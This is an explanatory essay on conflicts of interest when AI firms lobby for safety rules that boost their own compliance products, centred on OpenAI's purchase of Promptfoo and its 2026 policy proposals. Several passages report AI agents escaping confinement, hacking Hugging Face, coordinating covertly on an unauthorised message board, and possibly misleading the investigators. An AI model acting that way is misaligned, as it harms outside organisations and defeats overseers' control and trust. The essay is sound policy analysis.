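# Conflicts of interest when AI companies shape safety rules that create demand for their own compliance products

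## How a company can profit from a safety rule it must obey

A conflict of interest exists when someone trusted to judge impartially has a private stake in the judgement. The problem arises in AI policy because governments have begun to require companies that build or use AI systems to take safety measures such as testing the systems before release, checking users' ages, marking AI-generated images and getting outside audits. Each requirement creates a market for compliance products, which are the tools, services, licences and certificates that companies must buy if they cannot meet a rule on their own. Some companies that must obey AI safety rules also sell these products, own a business that sells them, or share an owner with one, and some of these companies have tried to shape the rules. The pattern is much older than AI, with cases in accounting, furniture, power tools, petrol and engineering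 standards.

### Three roles in one company

A company that must pay to comply with a safety rule can also help shape it by lobbying legislators, answering consultations, lending engineers to a drafting committee or funding a campaign. The same company can sell something the rule requires other companies to have.

Companies often hold two of these roles, and their motives are then easy to see. Most regulated companies lobby, and lawmakers expect them to ask for a cheaper rule. A smoke alarm maker that wants an alarm in every flat has an obvious motive. Motives are harder to judge when a company must obey a rule, helps shape it and sells products for complying with it. A company that asks for a burden on itself, as OpenAI did when it called for federal safety rules, appears to act against its own interest, and listeners reasonably take that as a sign of sincerity. If the company gains more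 from compliance sales than it loses to the rule, its request is very weak evidence of sincerity, though the company may still be sincere.

### Where lobbying ends and a conflict begins

Asking for a profitable law is not in itself a conflict of interest. In *Commentary On Boundary Between Professional Engineering Society and State Licensing Board*, the philosopher Michael Davis says a person has a conflict of interest when they are supposed to exercise judgement on someone else's behalf and have a connection or interest that makes sound judgement less likely. A lobbyist owes nobody that kind of judgement, but the official who hears the request has a duty to weigh it against the public interest. The Office of the Integrity Commissioner of Ontario, which regulates lobbying, makes the same distinction in *What is a conflict of interest*. Under its guidance, lobbyists may press a private interest,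 but they break the law if they knowingly put an official in a position to serve that interest instead of the public's.

American law gives lobbyists wide freedom. In the leading U.S. Supreme Court case, *Eastern R. Conf. v. Noerr Motors* (1961), 41 Pennsylvania truck operators and their trade association sued 24 railroads that had run a publicity campaign against trucking. The campaign relied partly on what publicists called the third-party technique, which makes paid propaganda look spontaneous, and Pennsylvania's governor had vetoed a bill that would have let trucks carry more weight. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight, Inc*, a unanimous Court held that the right to petition protected the campaign. Justice Hugo Black wrote that seeking laws for one's own advantage was "neither unusual nor illegal".

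The conflict arises when the company, or someone tied to it, takes a position that other people trust to be impartial. That person might sit on the committee that drafts a technical standard, audit other companies' compliance, advise a ministry as a scientific expert, or speak for children or consumers as a public-interest advocate. A front group relies on the same trust, because it presents itself as independent while a company or industry funds and directs it. The railroads broke no law by hiding that they wrote the material, but they still misled the people who read it.

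Medicine has the most developed account of such situations. *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* (National Academies, 2009) separates a primary interest, such as patients' welfare, from a secondary one, such as income. A conflict is a set of circumstances that creates a risk that the secondary interest will have undue influence, whether or not it ever does. The National Academies reject judging a conflict by a person's motives or actual decisions, as people accused of one often ask others to do. Outsiders can rarely establish a motive, and those who depend on a decision often cannot assess it, or can do so only after the damage. Many decisions are also close, with respectable reasons on each side. So an engineer from a testing company has a conflict from the day she joins a standards committee, even if every vote she later casts is right, and saying so does not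 criticize her character.

### Why a business might want regulation

Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) argues that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Economists had long explained it as a remedy for markets that fail the public. The state can compel people and companies cannot, and Stigler listed four things an industry may want from that power: cash subsidies, control over the entry of new rivals, rules on substitute and complementary products, and fixed prices. Cash is often the least attractive, because newcomers arrive to share it. Stigler explained American oil import quotas this way. The quotas cost consumers $5 billion a year, and the industry would have been equally happy with $2.5 billion in cash, but refiners would have had to split the cash with every new refinery.

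The item about substitutes and complements matters most for compliance products. In Stigler's example, butter producers want the state to suppress margarine and encourage bread. A safety rule can create demand for a compliance product, much as a law requiring people to put a spread on their bread would create demand for butter.

Stigler's main evidence concerned railroads and trucks. In the early 1930s every American state limited the weight of trucks. Texas and Louisiana allowed a payload of 14,000 pounds for trucks serving a single railroad station, but only 7,000 pounds for trucks that served two or more and so competed with the trains. Across 48 states, limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks, where rail journeys were long enough for trucks to pose little threat, and where roads were good. These three variables accounted for about half of the variation in the limits on four-wheel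 trucks. Stigler included road quality because the public had reason to worry about damage to highways, so the limits could reflect the public interest as well as private interests.

Later readers have qualified Stigler's claim. His article became the founding text on "regulatory capture", although it never uses the phrase, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*. ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022) warns against concluding that regulation is always worse than the problem it treats. According to the Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), the economist Sam Peltzman holds that a rule may do good on balance and still favour large firms. For example, proving a new drug safe and effective is expensive, and an established manufacturer can bear that cost more easily than a small innovator.

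Stigler's theory does not explain why the public goes along with such rules. Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) offers an answer based on his experience in government. In 1976 Yandle joined a federal council that reviewed proposed regulations. He expected to teach regulators some economics, but found that some businesses supported costly rules and feared the economists would get them removed. He compared this to laws that close bars on Sundays. Baptists campaign openly for these laws on moral grounds, while bootleggers, who sell liquor illegally, support them because they shut competitors for a day. The laws pass because the Baptists provide a respectable argument and the bootleggers provide money.

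In Yandle's story, the Baptists who support Sunday bar closings on moral grounds and the bootleggers who profit from them are separate groups. A company that sells compliance products can be both at once, with a safety team that believes in the rule and a sales team that has forecast the revenue. Either way, the argument for the rule has to be judged on its merits, because the fact that someone profits from a rule doesn't show whether it is a good one.

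Salop and Scheffman (1983) showed in *Raising Rivals' Costs* when a firm can profit from a burdensome rule. They considered a large firm that sets the market price and small rivals that follow it. Raising the rivals' costs benefits the large firm immediately, even if they all stay in business, whereas selling below cost, the usual way to drive rivals out, loses money now in the hope of making it back later. A mandatory product standard can shut rivals out at almost no cost to a firm that already meets it.

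The firm can gain even when its own costs go up. At its existing output, its profit rises if

*increase in price > increase in the firm's own average cost.*

Suppose a rule adds $10 to the small rivals' cost of producing each extra unit and $2 to the large firm's average cost. If the market price then rises by $6, the large firm earns $4 more on each unit it sells. The size of the price increase depends on how customers respond. If they would buy the same amount at any price, the large firm can charge $10 more. If they would all leave at the smallest increase, the price does not rise and the large firm earns $2 less per unit.

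A firm that follows this strategy profits because its rivals are weaker. A seller of compliance products profits by supplying those rivals, so it has reason to want them in business with money to spend. One company can do both, since the fees its rivals pay for compliance products raise their costs and add to its revenue. Neither kind of profit shows whether the rule is good. In a follow-up paper, *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation*, Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz (1984) noted that the same rule can make consumers better off and enrich a group of producers, and that hardly anyone had tested which of these explanations for regulation mattered more.

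### A test for capture

Regulatory capture is industry influence that produces rules serving private interests at the public's expense. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sets two conditions for capture in AI policy. The policy outcome must go against the public interest, and it must result from industry influence on policymakers through some identifiable mechanism. A useful rule that a company lobbied for is therefore not capture, and neither is a foolish rule that legislators thought up unaided. Conflict of interest and capture can each occur without the other. A conflicted committee can write a good standard, and open lobbying can capture a legislature without anyone breaching trust.

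The condition about the public interest is harder to apply than the others. In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with policy experts, none of whom then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI, and asked what regulation should achieve. The experts named 14 different goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, and no other goal came up in more than seven.

The interviewees' answers about mechanisms were more uniform. Companies can influence policymakers directly through meetings and lobbying, donations and job offers, control over what officials know, and the deference that comes from shared backgrounds or high status. They can also work indirectly through academics, journalists, public opinion, or private bodies that do regulatory work, such as auditors and standards bodies (mostly private organisations whose committees write technical standards that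 laws often adopt). Agenda-setting, or influencing what policymakers discuss and in what terms, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, the capture of academic research in 10 and the management of information in nine. Agenda-setting is probably the most important of these for a seller of compliance products, because it includes proposing the metrics by which a government will measure safety, and a company that sells the measuring tool would naturally propose its own metrics.

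The interviews give only limited support to the idea that AI companies want rules they can use against competitors. Most of the experts feared weak regulation or none, and only three discussed using policy this way. One of the three doubted that AI companies were trying to do so, since their products were not yet commercially successful, but that reason is less convincing now. A former congressional staffer thought that large companies might want the law to require what they already did, because they would avoid new spending while competitors would have to meet the same standard. Most interviewees did not think that industry had captured American AI policy, and Wei and colleagues caution against saying that it has.

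### An invented example

Suppose a rule requires a yearly safety test of a certain kind of AI system, and complying costs each of 201 companies $1m a year. One of these companies, the seller, also owns a testing product. It wins 30% of the other 200 as customers and charges each of them $400,000 a year. The customers spend the rest of their $1m on staff time and other work. The seller's 60 customers bring in $24m, of which it keeps $16.8m at a 70% margin. After subtracting its own $1m compliance cost, the seller is $15.8m a year better off because of the rule. Four customers would cover that cost.

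If the rule prevents $500m of harm a year, the public gains about $299m after total compliance costs of $201m. If it prevents only $100m, the public loses about $101m. Part of the compliance cost is profit for testing companies rather than a loss to society, but adding it back still leaves a gain in the first case and a loss in the second. The seller gains $15.8m and favours the rule in both cases, so its support is no evidence of which case is real.

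Whether the seller gets the rule it wants depends on who opposes it. The other 200 companies would lose $200m in total, so the seller would have no chance in one of the settings that Salop and colleagues model, where the winners must outbid the losers. But each company would lose only $1m and may leave the others to oppose the rule. Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that this imbalance between concentrated benefits and diffuse costs skews technology law towards large incumbents. A similar imbalance can also favour the rule's opponents. Two hundred companies with a trade association may well organise, while the public's $500m comes to less than two dollars a head in a country the size of the United States. The seller may then be the only party with a strong financial reason to argue for a rule worth having.

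The calculation changes if the seller can influence the rule's wording. Suppose the wording favours its product, perhaps by describing the test in terms competitors cannot easily match, and the seller's market share rises from 30% to 80%.

| | No rule | Neutral wording | Wording that favours the seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 0 | 60 | 160 |
| Sales | $0 | $24m | $64m |
| Profit on those sales | $0 | $16.8m | $44.8m |
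| Seller's own cost of complying | $0 | $1m | $1m |
| Net gain to the seller | $0 | $15.8m | $43.8m |

The seller gains $15.8m if the rule passes and another $28m if the wording favors its product. The wording is not always worth more than the rule itself. A seller that would win half the market under neutral wording gains $27m from the rule and only $16.8m more from wording that raises its share to 80%. But a company with a modest share and a distinctive product will often have more at stake in the wording than in whether to regulate at all.

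Wording that favors one seller also attracts less opposition. The 200 companies pay $1m each under either wording, at least until the seller uses its new position to raise prices. Rival testing companies immediately lose $40m in sales, but they may be small, new or not yet founded.

### Performance standards and design standards

Whether a rule's wording favors a particular product usually depends on whether the rule is a performance standard or a design standard. A performance standard states the result to be achieved and leaves the method open, while a design standard prescribes a particular method or technology. For example, "The system must refuse at least 99 of 100 dangerous requests" is a performance standard. "The developer must install a filter of the following type" is a design standard, and it benefits companies that make that type of filter.

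In an example from Yandle's article, American regulators required petrochemical plants to cut emissions by the same percentage at every stack. A target for the whole plant would have let managers cut where it was cheapest, and Yandle judged that it would have achieved the same reduction at much lower cost. The stack-by-stack rule lies somewhere between the two types, because it did not name a technology but did take away managers' choice of where to cut.

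Regulators may choose a design standard even if nobody lobbied for it. Yandle noticed that they have their own reasons to prefer simple, uniform rules, which leave fewer decisions to get wrong and are easier to enforce. An inspector can easily see whether a filter is there, for example. In much of AI safety, nobody can yet measure results reliably, so a rule that prescribes a method may be the only kind a regulator can enforce. A performance standard that only one patented product can meet is also a design standard in practice, as rival manufacturers complained in the American dispute over table saws.

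### What such companies know, and what they leave out

Regulators have good reasons to listen to companies with something to sell. The OECD's *Recommendation on Principles for Transparency and Integrity in Lobbying* (2010) treats lobbyists as representatives of valid interests who bring officials information they need. AI regulators depend on companies unusually heavily. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) argues that only a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models, could take primary responsibility for safeguards such as research on controlling models, protection against attempts to bypass their restrictions, and monitoring for illicit use. A committee without such companies could easily write rules that nobody can follow.

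A seller can also prove that compliance is feasible, which other regulated companies have a motive not to do. An industry facing a new rule tends to say that compliance is impossible or ruinously expensive. A working product with a price is better evidence against that claim than any expert's estimate, and the company that built it may be the only one in the industry willing to show it.

The same knowledge makes the company hard to check. One expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues recalled a congressional hearing to which a cryptocurrency exchange sent former senior officials who had worked against cybercrime. They mixed useful expert information with points that suited the company, and legislators had to separate the two. The expert also said that companies like to argue over technical details, where they have data that officials lack. Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI*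 that developers' own evaluations and safety techniques can steer regulators towards voluntary standards that industry controls. They do not claim that the techniques fail to work. Their argument concerns companies that want to avoid binding rules, whereas a seller of compliance products wants one passed. In both cases, however, the company's own tool becomes the measure of safety, and officials have little to compare it with.

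Officials can at least ask what an adviser sells, but many governments are poorly equipped to do even that. The OECD paper *Regulating lobbying activities to protect competition* (2026) finds that many countries' rules on transparency and accountability in dealings between interest groups and public officials lag behind best practice.

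## OpenAI's call for mandatory testing and its purchase of a testing company

On 9 March 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, announced that it would buy Promptfoo, a small company that sells tools for testing AI applications. On 9 September it asked Congress to make safety testing and independent assessment compulsory for developers of the most capable AI models. The link between the purchase and the proposal is indirect at best, although the timing suggests a closer one. The law OpenAI wants would bind a handful of AI developers, while Promptfoo sells mainly to ordinary businesses, which have their own reasons to test. OpenAI has stronger commercial reasons to want regulation than Promptfoo's sales, and several of them appear in its own proposals.

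### What OpenAI bought

Promptfoo's software tests a customer's AI application by attacking it as a hostile user might. According to The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies*, it sends messages through the application's chat window or programming interface, records any attack that works, analyses why it worked and tries a refined version. One kind of attack is prompt injection, in which someone inserts instructions into text that an AI system reads. The software also checks for leaks of private data and for failures specific to one business, such as a chatbot that promises customers something the company can't deliver, or a homework tutor that discusses politics. Ian Webster began building it in his spare time while leading an engineering team at Discord, a chat service, because ordinary security scanners could not find such problems.

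Webster and Michael D'Angelo launched the company in 2024, and it had 23 employees when OpenAI agreed to buy it. They wrote in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that 350,000 developers had used the software, as had teams at more than a quarter of Fortune 500 companies. Many of these users may have the free open-source version. In July 2025, just over 30 Fortune 500 companies were running the enterprise version. OpenAI did not disclose the price, but CRN, in *OpenAI Bets On AI Agent Security With Promptfoo Acquisition*, reported a valuation of about $119m.

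OpenAI planned to build the technology into Frontier, a platform it had launched in February for businesses to create and run AI agents. Early customers included Uber, the insurer State Farm, the software company Intuit and the laboratory supplier Thermo Fisher Scientific. Agents on Frontier can reach customer databases and internal ticketing systems, so an outsider who manipulates one can do real damage. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) listed security testing first among the benefits. It also described the technology partly as a compliance product, promising reporting tools that would help organisations document their tests and "meet growing governance, risk, and compliance expectations for AI".

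### What OpenAI asked for

OpenAI set out its proposals for federal rules in June 2026 in a blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. It recommended that large frontier developers hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance with safety requirements. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that already tests some models by agreement with their developers, would evaluate the most capable models before public release. The largest developers would also have to undergo periodic technical assessments by private assessors that CAISI certifies.

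In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their confined environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but its reporting rules did not cover the break-in, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In a post on 21 August, OpenAI asked the state to extend the law to models "under training or evaluation". Developers would have to monitor those models for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, which quotes the post, calls the request "a surprising 180". OpenAI had fought an earlier California bill that would have required safety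 testing, and it did not support SB 53 until the governor had signed it.

The September request came from Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called for mandatory national regulation and referred Congress to the June blueprint for its contents:

- common requirements for testing and independent assessment;
- stronger cybersecurity;
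- clear rules on reporting incidents;
- better national preparedness;
- shared measures of progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever more capable successors.

Lehane also wrote that the law should require developers to show that their safeguards work and to monitor their models for misalignment, in which a model pursues an objective in ways that violate what people intended. He said developers should also have to promptly notify, in writing, any organisation whose protected systems their models break into. In the same post, OpenAI endorsed four California bills, including SB 813 and AB 1405, which concern who may audit AI.

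Some press coverage overstated OpenAI's request. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* lists mandatory alignment-evaluation gates before deployment among the demands. Lehane mentioned such a gate only as a step OpenAI had taken itself, before wider internal use of its Astra model. The closest equivalent in the federal programme is the CAISI evaluation. Under the June blueprint, CAISI could recommend changes to a model but could not block its release, and if CAISI missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

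On 15 September OpenAI backed parts of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would require independent audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* describes this as the first time the company had supported a federal mandate for third-party assessments, although the June blueprint had already recommended one. The bill was still far from becoming law. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found on 17 September that none of those bills had reached the House floor.

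### Who would have to buy

Lehane wanted the requirements to cover "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" building the most capable systems, but not start-ups, small developers or researchers working far from the frontier. The FRONTIER Act has similar limits. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office says the yearly audit would apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, have revenues above $50m and have spent at least $1bn on AI development over three years. Developers with revenues above $5bn and at least $10bn of such spending would also have to retain an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body that the government licenses to assess AI systems.

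These companies are unlikely to become paying customers of Promptfoo. They employ many of the people who know most about testing models, and Promptfoo's website already listed teams at Anthropic and Google among the users of its open-source tool, which OpenAI has promised to keep open. The required tests would also mostly cover different dangers from the ones Promptfoo's tools are built to find. The FRONTIER Act is about catastrophes, such as a model that helps someone build a weapon or escapes its developer's control and contributes to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1bn of damage. Promptfoo's tools do cover jailbreaks, tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions, which matter for both kinds of danger. But software built to catch problems such as a chatbot making unauthorised promises would be little help in finding out whether a model can help design a pathogen.

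OpenAI also could not easily sell the assessments themselves. It could not be its own independent assessor, and its rivals would be unlikely to give an OpenAI subsidiary access to their unreleased models. An IVO might still license Promptfoo's software, and the FRONTIER Act would let IVOs subcontract specialised parts of their work.

Even on generous assumptions, OpenAI would be lobbying for costly duties on itself to win very little business. It would have far fewer potential customers than the 200 in the invented example above. Suppose ten rival developers came under the federal law and each paid OpenAI $1m a year for Promptfoo. The resulting $10m would be about 0.3% of the $3.3bn a year that a developer must, on average, have spent on AI to be in the FRONTIER Act's top tier.

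Frontier has many wealthy customers, but the federal proposals would not bind them. Uber and State Farm, for example, run AI agents on models that other companies trained. They have reason to test even without a law, since an insurer would be in trouble if its agent leaked policyholders' records. Webster and D'Angelo say they learned early on that security and safety tests were "the biggest blockers to shipping AI", especially at large enterprises. Businesses were buying the testing product for that reason before OpenAI made any of its 2026 proposals.

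Part of this demand comes from rules. Promptfoo's *EU AI Act*, a guide for users, explains how to test an application for practices that the European law prohibits. Promptfoo's *NIST AI RMF* covers testing against a voluntary risk framework from the American standards agency, and Promptfoo's *ISO 42001* describes a report card that maps an application's results to an international standard for managing AI. All three apply to ordinary businesses that use AI. OpenAI would therefore own a product whose market grows when governments regulate the users of AI, and it would have a direct conflict of interest if it asked for mandatory testing of every company that runs AI agents. Its September request to Congress, however, concerned only companies that build the most capable models.

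The federal rules could still affect Promptfoo's customers. Once CAISI has published standards for testing frontier models, corporate buyers may ask their software suppliers for similar evidence, and a tool already built into Frontier would be a convenient way to produce it. That depends on how well standards written for catastrophic risks can be adapted to customer service agents, and nobody has shown that they can be.

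### Larger interests in the same proposals

Two recommendations near the end of the June blueprint have more obvious commercial value. In the first, OpenAI proposed that federal agencies ban frontier AI from government systems unless it has been through a recognised safety evaluation. For sensitive work, agencies would also stop buying products that rely on unevaluated frontier models. An evaluation would work much like a licence to sell to the government. OpenAI would expect to have one, while a foreign developer or a newcomer might wait a long time. The security argument for the restriction is respectable, since few people would want an untested model handling defence work, but the restriction is also what Stigler called control over entry.

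OpenAI also urged the government to invest in AI-enabled cybersecurity and biological defence, and cited its own Cyber Action Plan for examples. OpenAI had widened access to Codex Security, an agent that looks for weaknesses in software, on the day it announced the Promptfoo purchase. Agencies could spend the money elsewhere, but only a few companies sell AI systems that do this well.

Lehane openly made the broadest commercial argument, writing that people and institutions will not adopt AI they do not trust, so strong safeguards are "part of the infrastructure required for widespread adoption". A cautious bank may well buy more from OpenAI once the law requires an outside party to check OpenAI's models. OpenAI also had to consider its reputation. Shah (2026) reports in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* that both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to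 the public, and that OpenAI's own agents had recently hacked another company.

### The charge of a regulatory moat

Critics have said much less about Promptfoo than about the cost of the rules to OpenAI's competitors. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, asked Darren Kimura about the August request. Kimura is the chief executive of AI Squared, which specialises in AI control systems. He said that wider monitoring duties would force competitors to spend heavily on staff and technology and could give established companies a "moat", but he also thought that the protections might still be necessary. His own company might gain business from such rules, so his warning does not look self-serving.

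OpenAI had used the same argument a year earlier, when it wanted fewer state requirements. "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot," it told California's governor. The Next Web's report on the September request describes the items on the list as things a well-resourced laboratory already does. If they became law, large companies would easily meet them, while smaller ones would have to build a department to do so.

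OpenAI responds that small companies would be exempt. Lehane wrote that a federal framework should not entrench incumbents, and that public standards would reduce the concentration of power because the leading laboratories now largely set their own rules. He acknowledged that OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of the California bills, and said it had reconsidered after the recent jump in AI capabilities.

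The exemption addresses the concern well for a ten-person start-up. Kimura's prediction depended on the requirements eventually reaching more companies, and SB 53's framework rules apply only to developers with at least $500m in annual revenue. The exemption addresses it less well for the rivals that OpenAI has most reason to fear. A newcomer with $1bn from investors and only $60m in sales would fall under the FRONTIER Act's audit requirement if its model was large enough.

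A firm that already complies with a burdensome rule faces very little new cost, so even a small rise in prices would meet Salop and Scheffman's condition for profiting from the rule. OpenAI says its new safeguards took "substantial engineering work" and delayed its research. It would benefit if the law required competitors to build similar safeguards, since it has already built its own.

The same fact supports a more generous reading. A developer that slows down for safety can lose ground to one that doesn't, so it may want a law that makes its rivals slow down too. The Next Web's article on the August request quotes a Google DeepMind employee who had joined more than 1,100 AI insiders in asking Washington for a way to slow the race. The employee made this point by asking whether anyone thought xAI, a rival developer, would ever slow down voluntarily. A company would ask for a rule that binds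 everyone at the frontier whether it was trying to hold back competitors or escape a race.

The specific rules OpenAI supports are better evidence than its general call for rules, and they are mixed. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* reports that Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, a frequent critic, was pleasantly surprised when OpenAI endorsed mandatory third-party audits in Illinois. That requirement went beyond the laws of California and New York. But the June blueprint would leave every release decision to the model's developer, and it would override state laws on the same risks once a federal framework was in place. OpenAI presents the override as a way to get strong safeguards with one set of rules. It would also shield the company from stricter laws that states might later pass.

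Miles Brundage, who once ran policy research at OpenAI and now leads an institute for AI verification, wrote that companies cannot complain about an irresponsible race "while fighting commonsense guardrails". He noted that less than a year earlier, some of the companies now asking for regulation had tried to overturn most state AI laws. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helps fund a political group that campaigns against state AI rules. The money is his own, but it gives critics another reason to doubt that OpenAI's support for state laws will last.

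Groups outside the AI industry also want mandatory audits. On 16 September, a coalition including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wrote to Senate leaders asking, as OpenAI had, for mandatory, independent auditing of AI models (ARI, 2026). The coalition also insisted that the government set the standards, because AI companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules that protect public safety", and that Congress leave states free to add their own. In Yandle's terms, the Baptists and the bootleggers both want audits but disagree about who writes the standards and whether states may go beyond them.

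### METR's investigation and OpenAI's credits

The Hugging Face incident also led to an early example of the outside scrutiny that these proposals would require. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining what its agents had done. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reported that roughly 1,200 of OpenAI's agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that nobody had authorised. The team also had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts of individual agents at work. The three could not read all this, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they called "often-unreliable".

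METR took no payment from OpenAI, in line with its standing policy, but it accepted free credits for OpenAI's models and used about $400,000 worth. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did much of the reading, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). A version of that model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. Greenblatt called the work a "slop-vestigation" because it relied so heavily on AI. The Next Web objected that OpenAI was the investigation's subject and funder and also made the tool it used.

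The free credits tied METR to OpenAI less closely than a fee would have. METR could not pay salaries with them, so it did not depend on OpenAI for income the way an accounting firm depends on its clients. But the amount of credits OpenAI gave determined how much of the evidence the team could examine, since few nonprofits can find $400,000 for a single inquiry. Money alone would not solve the separate problem of which model to use. A rival's model would have had no part in the attack, but using one would have required OpenAI to let a competitor's system process its confidential transcripts.

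OpenAI's control over access probably mattered more than the credits. It chose the dates the investigation would cover. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's plans to fix the problems. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the terms. In its favour, OpenAI invited the team back twice, the second time to supply a fuller set of transcripts after the team had pointed out gaps. The report opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions.

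METR relies on good working relationships with AI companies, and Wijk and colleagues knew that a bad experience might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. They wrote that this concern affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but that they stood by their findings. This is a conflict of interest under the National Academies' definition, whatever the outcome. It doesn't prove that the findings were too lenient, and the report was unflattering to the company, since it said that over a thousand of the company's agents had conspired without its knowledge.

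Promptfoo had no part in any of this, so the episode is not evidence that OpenAI profits from selling test tools. It does suggest that AI models are themselves a compliance product. In its June blueprint, OpenAI recommended that outside assessors use AI. If the law requires regular assessments and the assessors need AI to get through the records, they will have to buy access to models. A hundred investigations on the scale of METR's would cost $40m at the same rate. OpenAI would have to share that business with other developers, and the sum is modest for a company of its size, but a testing mandate is more closely linked to its model sales than to Promptfoo.

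The episode is also an argument for the mandate. METR had to worry about being invited back because OpenAI was free not to invite it. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO could see a top-tier developer's unredacted materials and records at any time. However, the developer would still hire the IVO, so the question of who chooses and pays the assessor remains.

### Anthropic's proposal

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models and one of OpenAI's main rivals, dealt with that question more fully in a framework published in June 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). The framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn more than $500m a year from AI or spend more than $1bn a year on AI research. They would have to test their own models for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. Within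 six months of the law being enacted, they would also have to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. The evaluator would see the developer's unredacted risk report and most capable models, and would publish a review stating any disagreement with the developer's conclusions.

The independence clause in Anthropic's proposal would require that an evaluator have no financial interest in the developer and that its reviewers have no major conflicts of interest. To qualify, evaluators would certify their independence from AI developers, which might mean disclosing their funding, shareholdings, board seats and employment. Under OpenAI's ownership, Promptfoo would presumably not qualify as an evaluator, even for other developers' models, though evaluators could still use its software.

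Under the clause, an evaluator could take a fee from the developer it reviews. Anthropic suggested that governments could pay evaluators or arrange a common industry fund, so that no evaluator depended on a particular developer. It also suggested that an agency could rate evaluators and assign the best of them to developers at random, to prevent "evaluator shopping", in which developers look for the most lenient reviewer. In the Hugging Face investigation, a common fund could have paid for METR's $400,000 of computing, and random assignment would have eased METR's worry about being invited back. But Anthropic offered both measures as options. If legislators adopted only the core requirement, developers would choose their own evaluators and probably pay them.

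| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and security products | Promptfoo (purchase announced in March 2026), to become part of Frontier; Codex Security | Claude Code Security |
| Outside scrutiny it supports | Yearly third-party audit; CAISI evaluation before release; periodic assessment by certified bodies | Regular published review by a qualified independent evaluator |
| Who pays the assessor | Developer retains its auditor; government grants help new assessors | Developer engages the evaluator; government money or an industry fund suggested |
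| Power to stop a release | None for CAISI | Several options, including a ban on further releases until violations are corrected |
| State laws on frontier safety | Federal law should override them | Federal law should override them only if it is at least as strong as Anthropic's framework, and then narrowly |

Anthropic also has commercial interests. Claude Code Security, which it launched in February 2026, scans software for vulnerabilities, and the framework would require developers to test their defences against intruders regularly. There are again few potential buyers, and most can build such tools themselves. The argument that regulation protects established companies applies to Anthropic about as well as it does to OpenAI, since both could meet most of the requirements sooner than a new competitor. However, Anthropic also proposed that an agency or a court be able to halt its releases,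 which a company that only wanted to burden its rivals would have little reason to do.

In September 2026, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). British testing was voluntary. The law Anthropic proposed for the United States would require an outside review, though the company could still turn away a particular evaluator unless the government had assigned it.

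## Accountants and rating agencies paid by the companies they judge

American law requires listed companies to have an outside firm audit their accounts, and for decades it let banks and other regulated investors hold a company's bonds only if a recognised agency rated them highly enough. Audits follow the auditee-pays model, in which the company chooses and pays its auditor, and most bond ratings work in a similar way. The company wants a favourable verdict, while the investors who rely on the verdict have no say in who gives it. A strict auditor risks losing the client to a more lenient one. The FRONTIER Act would also let AI developers choose their assessors.

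### How the law created demand for audits

After the stock market crash of 1929, Congress made audits compulsory and gave the work to independent accountants, who had asked for it. In 1933, while senators were also considering government auditors, Arthur Carter, the head of New York State's society of certified public accountants, urged a Senate committee to choose independent accountants. When Senator Alben Barkley asked who audited the accountants, Carter answered, "Our conscience." The Securities Act of 1933 required companies that sold shares or bonds to the public to supply accounts certified by an independent accountant, and rules under a 1934 law extended this requirement to the annual reports of listed companies.

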